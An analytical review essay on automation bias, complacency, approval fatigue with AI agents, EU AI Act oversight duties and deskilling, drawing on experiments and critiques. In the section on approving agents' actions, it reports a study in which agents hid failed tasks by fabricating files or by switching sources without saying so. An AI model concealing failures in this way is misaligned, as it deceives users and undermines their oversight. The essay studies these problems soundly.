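Skitka concludes that commission errors arise mainly because people act before they check other sources. This conclusion fits the simulator results, although students reading scenarios at a desk do not have to fly a plane. On this account, the bias affects how people search for evidence more than how they weigh it.

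### Cognitive surrender

Many recent experiments use chatbots instead of warning panels. Shaw and Nave (2026) introduced the term "cognitive surrender" in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task, such as a long division, but keeps reasoning about the rest.

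Their three experiments and a small online replication had 1,372 participants. Each tried to solve seven puzzles based on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known item from the original test, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random. It always included a short explanation.

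In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, 121 of them without the chatbot. The unaided group solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who had access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly, about 25 points more than the unaided group, and 31.5% when it was set to answer wrongly, about 14 points less (15 in the paper's abstract). These figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which they never opened the chatbot. When they consulted it, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

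The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of first, and the unaided group got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Somebody who had already settled on 10 cents and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would count as having followed it. The loss of 14 points is a better measure of the harm, because it compares people who had the chatbot with people who did not.

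Time pressure made people less accurate with or without AI. Money and feedback had a larger effect on how they used the chatbot. In the third experiment, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they were right. They overrode 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. When the chatbot was set to answer wrongly, their accuracy was 45.5%, compared with 30.7% in the control group. But they also did better without the chatbot, scoring 64.2% on a puzzle, compared with 42.4% in the control group. Faulty AI therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 points with incentives and feedback and by about 12 points without them, so incentives and feedback made people better at the puzzles but did not protect them from bad advice.

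When people's accuracy rises and falls with the AI's, Shaw and Nave treat this as the behavioural sign of surrender. But the same pattern would appear if people thought hard about the chatbot's explanation and missed the error. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, which could mean that they checked more or that their checks worked better. Accuracy and follow rates show that people adopted the AI's answers, but are weaker evidence that they had stopped thinking.

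### Losing the answer "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people would rather not answer at all, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were each asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

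The table shows how often participants declined to answer. In the versions with money at stake, they gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live chatbot on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: prepared wrong answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2: money at stake | 21% | 2% |
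| 3: no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3: money at stake, with reminders | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4: advice shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

Participants with AI answered more questions than unaided participants but got fewer right. In the second experiment, without money at stake, unaided participants were right 28% of the time and their average confidence was 30 out of 100, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. Participants with AI were right 10% of the time, with an average confidence of 76. With money at stake, people asked for advice a little less often (in the third experiment, 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3) and were right more often, but they still rarely declined.

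Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may change how sure people need to be before they answer. Their confidence data allow a simpler explanation. Participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so it made sense to answer whenever they thought they were more likely than not to be right. Participants with AI were on average 74% confident when money was at stake, so given their confidence they were right to answer. The unaided participants, at 38%, should have declined most of the questions but declined only 21%. The AI may have convinced people that they knew the answer without changing their threshold for answering. That is still harmful, but the problem would then be what they believed about the answer rather than their willingness to admit ignorance.

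Capraro told IBM Think that people usually combine a human adviser's opinion with their own, whereas these participants seemed to hand the judgement over. The experiments did not include a human adviser, so they cannot show whether a confident friend who misremembered the film would have had less effect.

### Teachers and pathologists

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) compared human and machine advice. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10, and randomly attributed the mark to a colleague or to an algorithm. The teachers also saw a list of which of the student's five answers were correct. The existing mark was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The teachers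 then gave their own marks.

When the mark of 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.59 points if they thought an algorithm had. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the 1.39-point gap. When the 5 was too lenient, it made no detectable difference whether teachers thought it came from a colleague or an algorithm. The result therefore doesn't support the broad title of an announcement by Monash University, one author's university, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*.

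The label also matters less than the mark teachers were shown. When that mark was labelled as a human's, they still missed the fair mark by 1.4 points in one version and 1.9 in the other, even though they could have worked it out by counting. Anchoring on the 5 would explain this, regardless of who gave it. Some of the gap may also reflect teachers' ordinary discretion, which can't be measured separately because no group marked the exercise without seeing a mark first.

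Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to the teachers' belief that a harsh algorithm is competent. This explanation is doubtful because they also report that teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the human grader's in both versions. The teachers gave these ratings after marking, and may have been partly trying to make sense of what they had done.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, a harder task because nobody can simply count the cells. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both sessions, they worked under time pressure on half of the images.

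In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI (7%), an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong judgement when the AI was also wrong. The share of initially correct judgements that experts abandoned must be higher, because the 560 include assessments in which the expert had been wrong alone. In 29 assessments, the AI helped an expert change from a wrong judgement to a correct one. Although this was fewer than the 38 changes for the worse, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth overall with AI. This is possible because an estimate can become much more accurate without changing from wrong to right. Time pressure did not make the 38 errors more frequent, but it made them larger.

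Some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway, because pathologists do not always give the same estimate when they see the same image twice. No group repeated the task without AI to show how often this happens. Even so, the rate is similar to the 6% to 11% of correct judgements lost to wrong advice in earlier studies in other medical fields.

Rosbach and colleagues also report an anchoring effect, in which the AI's estimate influenced the experts' final estimate almost as much as their own first estimate did. This influence is not in itself a bias because, as they note, people generally do well to give well-meant, independent advice about half the weight, and the experts came close to that. Anchoring would be a mistake here only if the AI's estimate deserved less weight than the experts gave it, for instance because an expert could see that it was far off.

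Expertise does not always protect people from automation bias. DHInsights reports experiments led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas in which doctors judged how well a treatment worked on patients whom an AI had classified by their sensitivity to it. In one experiment, patients healed at the same rate with and without the treatment, but the doctors did not notice that it had no effect. They did about as badly as lay people had in an earlier study. In the pathology study, by contrast, more experienced experts relied on the AI less.

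### Whether it is a bias at all

It is reasonable to follow a source that is usually right, even though doing so will sometimes lead to mistakes. An experimenter can always produce such mistakes by planting errors in the source. Shaw and Nave concede that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be the best policy when the system performs better than the person.

Their own results illustrate the point. The AI was wrong on about half of the puzzles, far more often than GPT-4o would have been without the hidden instructions, and people with access to it still solved about 51% overall, compared with 46% without it. If *q* is the share of faulty answers, the average benefit of access in percentage points is

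25.2 × (1 − *q*) − 14.3 × *q*,

assuming that people would behave the same way at other error rates. This stays positive until about 64% of the answers are faulty. With 5% faulty, the gain would be about 23 points. The same calculation for the simulator experiment shows that the aid improved the students' total as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. It in fact failed on 12%.

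These totals count every error equally, so they would mislead if the events the aid missed were the dangerous ones. But they show that planted errors can have a large effect even when the harm in daily use is small. They also show why the film experiments cannot settle the matter. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, since the advice was nearly always wrong. The delegation did turn out badly, but whether it was reasonable depends on what the participants had grounds to expect, and people who have seen chatbots answer film questions well had some grounds to expect good answers again. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on three more advanced models, all three failed on the hardest question but were frequently correct on the others.

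The studies differ greatly in what participants could have known. Shaw and Nave hid the error rate, and only the group that received feedback could learn it as they went along. Pathologists could check the AI's figure against the slide, but their own visual estimates were also uncertain. The students in the simulator knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. The teachers had a list in front of them that gave the answer, so they did not need to know how often the grader was wrong.

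Even a sensible rule of deferring will lose people some answers they could have found by themselves. This weakens one reply to the rationality objection, which is that people lost answers they would have found without help. On average, the unaided groups solved 14 more puzzles in every hundred than people with a faulty chatbot, and they remembered nearly three times as many film details as people with AI. But if someone has to solve each puzzle herself to learn which answers are wrong, the chatbot saves her nothing. The loss counts as a mistake only where checking was worth the effort, which depends on how much effort it takes and how much harm an error would do. The gauges and the teachers' list are the clearest cases, because a glance or a count would have been enough, and the aided students' tracking shows no benefit from not looking.

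In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with a chatbot were 77% confident and people without one were 65% confident. Both groups were overconfident, by about 26 and 20 points respectively, so roughly half of the increase in confidence matched a real improvement in accuracy. More worryingly, confidence hardly responded to errors. It did not fall significantly among people who had received more faulty answers, and in the third experiment, which asked about each puzzle separately, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Trusting a source that turns out to be wrong can be reasonable, but someone who feels equally sure either way cannot use her confidence to decide which answers to check.

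There is a good case for calling this reliance a bias when people could easily have made a reliable check but did not. The case is much weaker when they had nothing better to go on than the machine's usual record. How much harm such reliance does in ordinary use is unknown, because the errors in these experiments were planted or came from questions chosen to produce them.

People can also rely too little on automated advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and that on average the predictions did not improve their performance. The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, an error known as correlation neglect. The ChatBench workers and Campagner's clinicians also underused AI advice overall.

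Part of the difference may be due to when people saw the advice. Campagner's clinicians and the ChatBench workers answered before they saw any, so they already had a view to defend. Shaw and Nave's participants could open the chatbot before they had thought about the puzzle, and in the last of the film experiments the advice appeared without participants asking for it. If automation bias is mainly a failure to search, it should be strongest when people see an answer before they start searching.

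## Complacency and the weakening of human oversight

A user who studies every output in her first week with a system may check very few by her tenth week, because almost all have been right. She has become complacent if she checks less than the failure rate and the stakes call for. Complacency does the most harm where an organisation has installed a system it would not have trusted without human review and relies on her to catch the errors.

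### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of this problem comes from refineries and similar plants, where an automatic controller runs the process and a person watches it. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who distrust operators automate every task they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to monitor the controller and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

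An operator who takes over from an automatic controller must know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time for that. Something is probably wrong with the process too, so the job requires more skill than usual, and the operator may have lost some skill through lack of practice.

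Bainbridge claimed that even a highly motivated person cannot monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can signal problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks slowly, the controller may open the inlet valve a little further every hour, and the level will look normal until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously for this reason.

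Bainbridge concluded that the person monitoring a computer's decisions "has been given an impossible task". A computer can weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster, so the operator cannot follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should decide which decisions to accept.

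That is too strong in general, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone who couldn't draw up a railway timetable can still see that it puts one train in two places at once. The argument is strongest where checking takes the same abilities as doing the task, as it largely does when a radiologist reviews a program's reading of a scan.

Bainbridge knew of one plant where operators would switch the process to manual at night unless managers were present. This presumably made the operators less bored and certainly gave them practice, though a manager might see it only as disuse of the automation. In plants where operators rarely need to intervene, they get almost no practice. Bainbridge's final irony was therefore that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

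### Vigilance and operators out of the loop

Bainbridge took the half-hour limit from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, whose participants watched a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and had to report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and roughly a quarter after that. So people can monitor for longer than Bainbridge allowed, but they do it badly. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (Sharpe and Tyndall, 2025) goes further and argues that perfect vigilance is fundamentally impossible.

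Mackworth's participants had nothing else to do, but most operators have other tasks. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how people monitor automation while they are busy. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed.

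For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, either high (it caught seven malfunctions in eight) or low (a little over half). For the others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were catching about 33% of the automation's failures, compared with about 82% for those with varying reliability.

Some people in the constant condition had poor automation, so high reliability alone cannot explain the result. Consistent behavior seems to have been enough to make people stop watching the automation closely. But even the "high" reliability level was low by the standards of real equipment, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about systems that almost never fail.

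When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. Malfunctions in the simulator came every minute or so, and each session lasted only half an hour, which may explain the apparent conflict with Mackworth's results. Competing work and rare signals probably each weaken monitoring, and many operators face both.

Complacency can be explained without assuming that the operator is lazy or overconfident. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model of human performance, built as a network of simple connected units, that reproduces the basic complacency effect, the benefit of varying reliability, and the effect of periodically returning control to the operator. These results do not prove that people work the same way as the model.

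An operator who notices a failure must then decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied this with a navigation task that an expert system (a program built from specialists' rules) could take over to different degrees. They measured situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around her and what it means. When the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide. People who had kept more control over the task lost less of their awareness.

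Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working on the problem to passively receiving the results. If they are right, keeping an operator's eyes on the screen is not enough, because someone who only watches may not take in what the system did.

Automating some parts of a task may do less damage than automating others. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 30 people worked on a simulated control task in which the computer took over different functions, such as generating options, choosing between them or carrying out the choice. People gained most from automation that carried out the choice, as long as it worked. When it failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. A company that measured only ordinary performance would therefore have chosen the automation that made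 recovery harder.

### Complacency and bias as effects of attention

Researchers first studied complacency in people monitoring automated systems, and automation bias in people receiving advice from them. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* that both effects depend on how people allocate attention.

Their model starts with conditions that incline a user to pay less attention to an automated task: a reliable and consistent system, other work to do, and a trusting attitude. She then checks the raw information less often, or looks at it without taking it in. As long as the automation works, her inattention has no bad consequences, which encourages her to pay even less attention. If the automation then fails to report a problem, she misses it, and if it gives a wrong directive, she follows it (a commission error). Once she notices a failure,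 she becomes more careful again, at least for a time.

Skitka concluded that people act before they check, but people may also look without taking anything in. In an experiment by Duley and colleagues, the gauges were in the middle of the display that participants used for steering. Participants could hardly avoid seeing the gauges, and an eye tracker would have recorded this as checking, but they still missed failures of the automation.

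Parasuraman and Manzey found both effects in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias. According to the model, this is because a warning changes what a person believes about the system, but her daily experience keeps rewarding her for ignoring the warning.

The model does not specify how much attention people should give a system, so an experimenter can show that people gave it less attention than before, or less than another group did, but not that they gave it too little.

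### How often an operator should look

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missing a failure does not prove an operator was complacent. An operator with several displays can look at only one at a time, so she will miss some failures even if she divides her attention as well as possible. If a display almost never shows anything wrong, the best plan may be to look at it rarely. Proving complacency requires evidence that she looked less often than she should have. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be poor design.

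The standard they ask for can be worked out in a simple case. Suppose a system processes one case after another, and at each case there is a small chance *r* that it develops a fault. Once faulty, it gets every case wrong until someone looks and resets it. A look costs *c*, each wrong case costs *h*, and the operator looks after every *n* cases. Looking then costs *c*/*n* per case. Each fault spoils about *n*/2 cases before she finds it, so faults cost about *rhn*/2 per case. The total is smallest when

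*n* = √(2*c*/(*rh*)).

If a look takes one minute and each wrong case takes two minutes to fix, this simplifies to *n* = √(1/*r*). The operator should look every 10 cases if the system develops a fault once in 100 cases, and every 100 cases if it does so once in 10,000. The table shows the minutes lost to looking and repairs over 10,000 cases.

| How often a fault starts | Looks every 10 cases | Looks every 100 cases |
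|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 cases | about 2,100 | about 7,500 |
| Once in 10,000 cases | about 1,000 | about 200 |

An operator who checks once every 100 cases is complacent with the first system but checks the second at the right rate. If she checks the second system every 10 cases, she spends five times as much time as she needs to.

Each fault in the better system also does more damage. If the operator checks each system at the best rate for it, a fault spoils about 50 cases before she finds it on the better system, compared with about five on the worse one. The better system still spoils far fewer cases overall because it so rarely goes wrong. But an investigator who examines only the accident will find that the operator let dozens of cases pass without checking, and may call her complacent even though she was following the best available policy.

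How often she should check depends on the harm each failure causes as well as the failure rate. If each wrong case on the better system took 200 minutes to fix instead of two, she should go back to checking once every 10 cases. Complacency could therefore come from underestimating either how often the system fails or how much harm a failure does. Aerossurance's article describes a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, to replace the word "complacency" with two separate ideas, perceiving a risk and tolerating it. An operator who does not know about a risk needs to be told about it, but telling one who already knows and accepts it would not help.

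The label does need to be used with some such discipline. The same article reports that British rail investigators found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005. In one near miss, a team had walked back along an open line before lunch without trouble and assumed it could do the same afterwards. That assumption explains something about this team's reasoning, but a category that covers three-quarters of cases explains much less.

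In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) worked out the optimal way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and applied this standard to data from an earlier experiment. In their model, the optimum was the same whatever the automation's reliability, so high reliability did not justify monitoring less. People with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently than they should have, but their monitoring improved over time, whereas complacency should make it worse. They may still have been learning how to divide their attention.

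Some behaviour that researchers have called complacent may be sensible, as Moray and Inagaki's objection shows, but an operator can defend her behaviour on those grounds only if she has some idea of the failure rate. After 300 faultless cases, she has fairly good evidence that the system fails less often than once in 100 cases. She would need about 30,000 faultless cases for equally good evidence that it fails less often than once in 10,000. An operator who relaxes after a month without failures may be treating the system as a hundred times more reliable than her experience can show.

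### Why better systems make rare failures harder to catch

As a system improves and errors become rarer, even an operator who examines every output will find that a larger share of her suspicions are false alarms. If she notices half of all errors and wrongly suspects 2% of correct outputs, about one suspicion in five is justified when one output in 100 is wrong. When one output in 10,000 is wrong, only about one suspicion in 400 is justified, and she will probably learn to dismiss them all.

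People also miss targets more often when the targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for tools in pictures of cluttered objects, much as a baggage screener does. When half of the pictures contained a tool, searchers missed 7% of the tools. When one in 100 pictures contained a tool, they missed 30%. They looked at every picture, so failing to look cannot explain the difference.

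A checker who reviews 200 outputs a day would see about two errors a day from the worse system but only one every 50 working days from the better one. With the better system, she has few chances to learn what the errors look like, and those that remain may be the least obvious, since developers tend to fix the ones people notice. An organisation that expects the same person to catch the same share of errors after each upgrade is likely to overestimate its safety.

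A more reliable system is still better to rely on, even when people catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose errors fall from one in 100 outputs to one in 10,000, and the share that people catch falls from a half to a tenth. The average number of uncaught errors in every 10,000 outputs would then fall from 50 to 0.9. Weaker oversight matters most when an organisation gives the system more dangerous work because it is more reliable, and assumes that a person will still catch its mistakes.

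### Approving the actions of AI agents

AI agents, which take many steps towards a goal with little direction, combine most of the conditions that weaken monitoring. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi review older research on automation and apply it to agents. They note that an agent's user has to pursue her own goal while granting permissions, judging whether each step is safe and foreseeing its consequences. After enough requests, she may develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what she approves.

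Participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' study monitored very well when they had nothing else to do. Hardly anyone uses a coding agent that way, because a programmer who watches every step might as well write much of the code herself. The agent is useful to her because she can answer email or start a second agent while it works, but the participants monitored badly when they had other tasks to do.

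Agents also produce material faster than anyone can read it. If an agent changes 2,000 lines of code in ten minutes and a programmer can carefully review 400 lines an hour, she needs five hours to review it all, so she will look for a shortcut. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are often reasonable, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or when no test covers the fault.

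Bainbridge had already concluded that if an operator must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. Few developers of AI agents would accept that constraint, because speed is a large part of what they sell.

Users who approve an agent's steps one at a time can underestimate the risk of a long task. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to finish a task, and each step has an independent one in 1,000 chance of going wrong. The user will find about 999 of every 1,000 steps harmless, so she will pay less attention to each one. But the chance that a whole task contains at least one bad step is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Some bad steps can be undone, but one that deletes a customer database can do serious harm even if the other 199 go well.

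The steps also depend on one another. A user may approve installing a program, then opening a network connection, then copying a file, and see nothing wrong with each step, although together they send private data to a stranger. To notice this, she has to keep the whole sequence in mind. Endsley and Kiris found that this kind of situation awareness declined when people stopped doing the task themselves.

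Bainbridge worried about controllers that concealed faults by compensating for them. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar problem in agents. They cite a study in which agents that could not complete a task concealed the failure, for instance by fabricating files or using a different source when they could not reach the original. A user who looks only at the finished report has no sign that the task failed.

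Mitchell and colleagues sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". The phrase covers several changes that differ in how long they last. A tired user may be attentive again after a night's sleep, but one who has learned that requests are nearly always harmless will still believe it the next day, perhaps correctly. Lost skill may take much longer to recover. Much of the evidence they cite comes from self-reports, older automation or tasks such as essay writing, so the claim that overseeing agents causes all of these changes is a plausible extrapolation that needs direct tests.

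Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training on those approvals may produce agents that sound more confident, which makes careful review even less likely. This could happen without any developer intending it if the measure of success counts approvals regardless of how carefully people gave them.

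One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that she has to authorise, often while a plan is already running. This difference is real, but it does not show that people cannot adapt. A user may learn to let an agent work freely on a copy of her files and review only the final changes. However, most users may not learn this before something goes wrong, because harmful failures are too rare for them to learn from quickly.

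It is also hard to tell good adaptation from declining vigilance. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, which may mean that their attention is waning. By Moray and Inagaki's standard, it may equally mean that they have learned how good the agent is. Planting known errors and counting how many of them reviewers catch would help to separate the two, although Bainbridge warned that artificially raising the failure rate would make operators lose trust in the system.

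### What Article 14 requires

Despite these difficulties, lawmakers increasingly require human oversight. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring, credit and policing, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret and override its outputs, and stop it. The article also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires that the overseer be able to remain aware of it.

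These duties do not yet apply. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The article is realistic to mention automation bias, but awareness of the bias is a weak protection against it. The students in Skitka's simulator had been warned about their aid, and it still misled them. Mitchell and colleagues make the related criticism that governance frameworks describe what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether people can realistically do it at each decision.

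A defender of Article 14 can reply that it places duties on developers and that an interface which makes oversight impossible would not comply. The article also does not require one person to watch a screen all day. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which specialists look for patterns across many cases and can have the system retrained. For example, a radiologist may miss the one bad result in 10,000, but a colleague who compares a month of results with later diagnoses may notice that the program has become less accurate on scans from a new machine. Systemic oversight avoids much of the vigilance problem, but it finds such errors too late to help the first patients affected.

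Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. This is a stricter test than whether a person was present. If a system makes errors in 5% of cases and a regulator will accept only 1%, the overseer must catch at least 80% of the errors and add none. An organisation can use realistic cases to test whether its staff can do this. If they catch only half the errors, 2.5% of cases will still go wrong.

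### Green's argument that oversight legitimises flawed systems

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require. The policies then make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials can answer any objection by pointing to the person who makes the final decision.

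Suppose a welfare office wants to use a program that wrongly flags many honest claimants for fraud. Critics might block the program if it made the decisions alone, but they relent when the office promises that a caseworker will review each flag. The caseworker has four minutes per case and sees a risk score before she opens the file, so she confirms most of the flags. The claimants are hardly better off than if the program had decided alone, but without the promised review it might never have been approved.

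Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and give evidence that the kind of human oversight it plans works. The public should then be able to review the justification and evidence before the agency goes ahead. This puts the burden of proof on the agency instead of the caseworker.

Defenders of human oversight usually answer the charge that it replaces all other scrutiny by pointing out that it is one safeguard among several. The AI Act also requires risk management and an appropriate level of accuracy, and Gaube and colleagues describe human oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. But the risks that remain after good testing are largely those that nobody foresaw, and a person who has watched the system work correctly for a year is poorly prepared to notice them.

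Removing people is also risky. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a commentary on Bainbridge's paper, argues that specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability, even though few of their solutions would work without that variation. For example, a caseworker may know that a claimant's odd bank payments come from a relative's funeral fund, which no one thought to include in the program's data. She can use that knowledge only if she has the time and authority to depart from the score.

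Green's argument is therefore most convincing when applied to reviewers who must approve a stream of outputs quickly. It is weaker when applied to an appeals officer who hears from the claimant and has an afternoon for each case. Appeals officers cost much more, and an agency that adopts a program to save money will be tempted to describe its quick reviewers as if they did the same job.

### The moral crumple zone

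Ineffective oversight may also determine who gets blamed for an accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the blame can fall on a human operator who had little control over what happened but was the nearest person to it. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

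One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve was closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but this meant only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The designers had given the operators a misleading light, though it is easy in hindsight to fault the operators for not using other instruments to work out that the valve was open.

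Operators are sometimes at fault. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. American accident investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. Most people would hold her partly responsible, and calling her a crumple zone, meaning a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure, should not excuse her.

But the investigators also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency, which it could have expected in people who sat for hours in a car that mostly drove itself. Prosecutors charged the driver but found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver was at fault, but the blame fell mainly on her even though she had the least power over how the job was designed. Elish's idea can apply even when the operator is at fault, as long as she bears more of the blame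 than her control over events justifies.

Another reply is that people take more care when they expect to be held accountable for mistakes. The evidence for this is thin, since making pilots accountable had no significant effect in Mosier and colleagues' study. Accountability cannot help people exceed the limits of their attention, and it may encourage them to keep neat records of their approvals instead of checking more carefully.

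Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. The AI Act partly guards against this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Someone who runs a coding agent on her own laptop has no organisation to do this. She wants the work finished and grants the permissions herself, and the developer's notice tells her to check the results. If the agent deletes her client's files at step 140 of a task, the log will record her approval of the deletion.

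## Loss of skill through long use

A programmer who has let an agent write her commands for two years may no longer be able to write them herself, and a beginner who started with the agent may never have learned how.

### Losing a skill, never acquiring it, and losing confidence in it

*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* uses "deskilling" only when people lose competence they already had because automation leaves them less practice. Someone who never learned to do a task also can't do it without the tool, but she has lost nothing. A person may also keep a skill but stop believing she has it, and so hand over work she could do well.

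Losing a skill, never learning it, and losing confidence in it require different evidence and different remedies. To show that a doctor has lost a skill, researchers have to test her without the tool before and after a period of using it. To show that a student failed to learn a skill, they need a comparison group of similar students who learned without the tool. To detect lost confidence, they have to measure both what people can do and what they think they can do. An afternoon without the tool may restore lost confidence, and a rusty skill usually comes back faster than it was first learned, but someone who never learned the skill has to start from the beginning.

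Lost confidence has been studied least, and none of the main experiments on AI measured it. It could matter a good deal, because a person who wrongly thinks she can't do something will stop practising it and may then lose the skill.

### Cognitive offloading

Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for using something outside the head, such as a shopping list, to reduce the mental work of a task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2016 review by Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert, which found that offloading improves performance at the time but reduces what people can later remember or do unaided. The review also found that people often offload because they misjudge their own abilities.

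Some of the best-known evidence that long use erodes skill is weak. A 2011 study reported that people remember less when they expect to be able to look something up, but parts of it have repeatedly failed to replicate. Habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years, but they were not assigned to use it, so the navigation may not have caused the difference.

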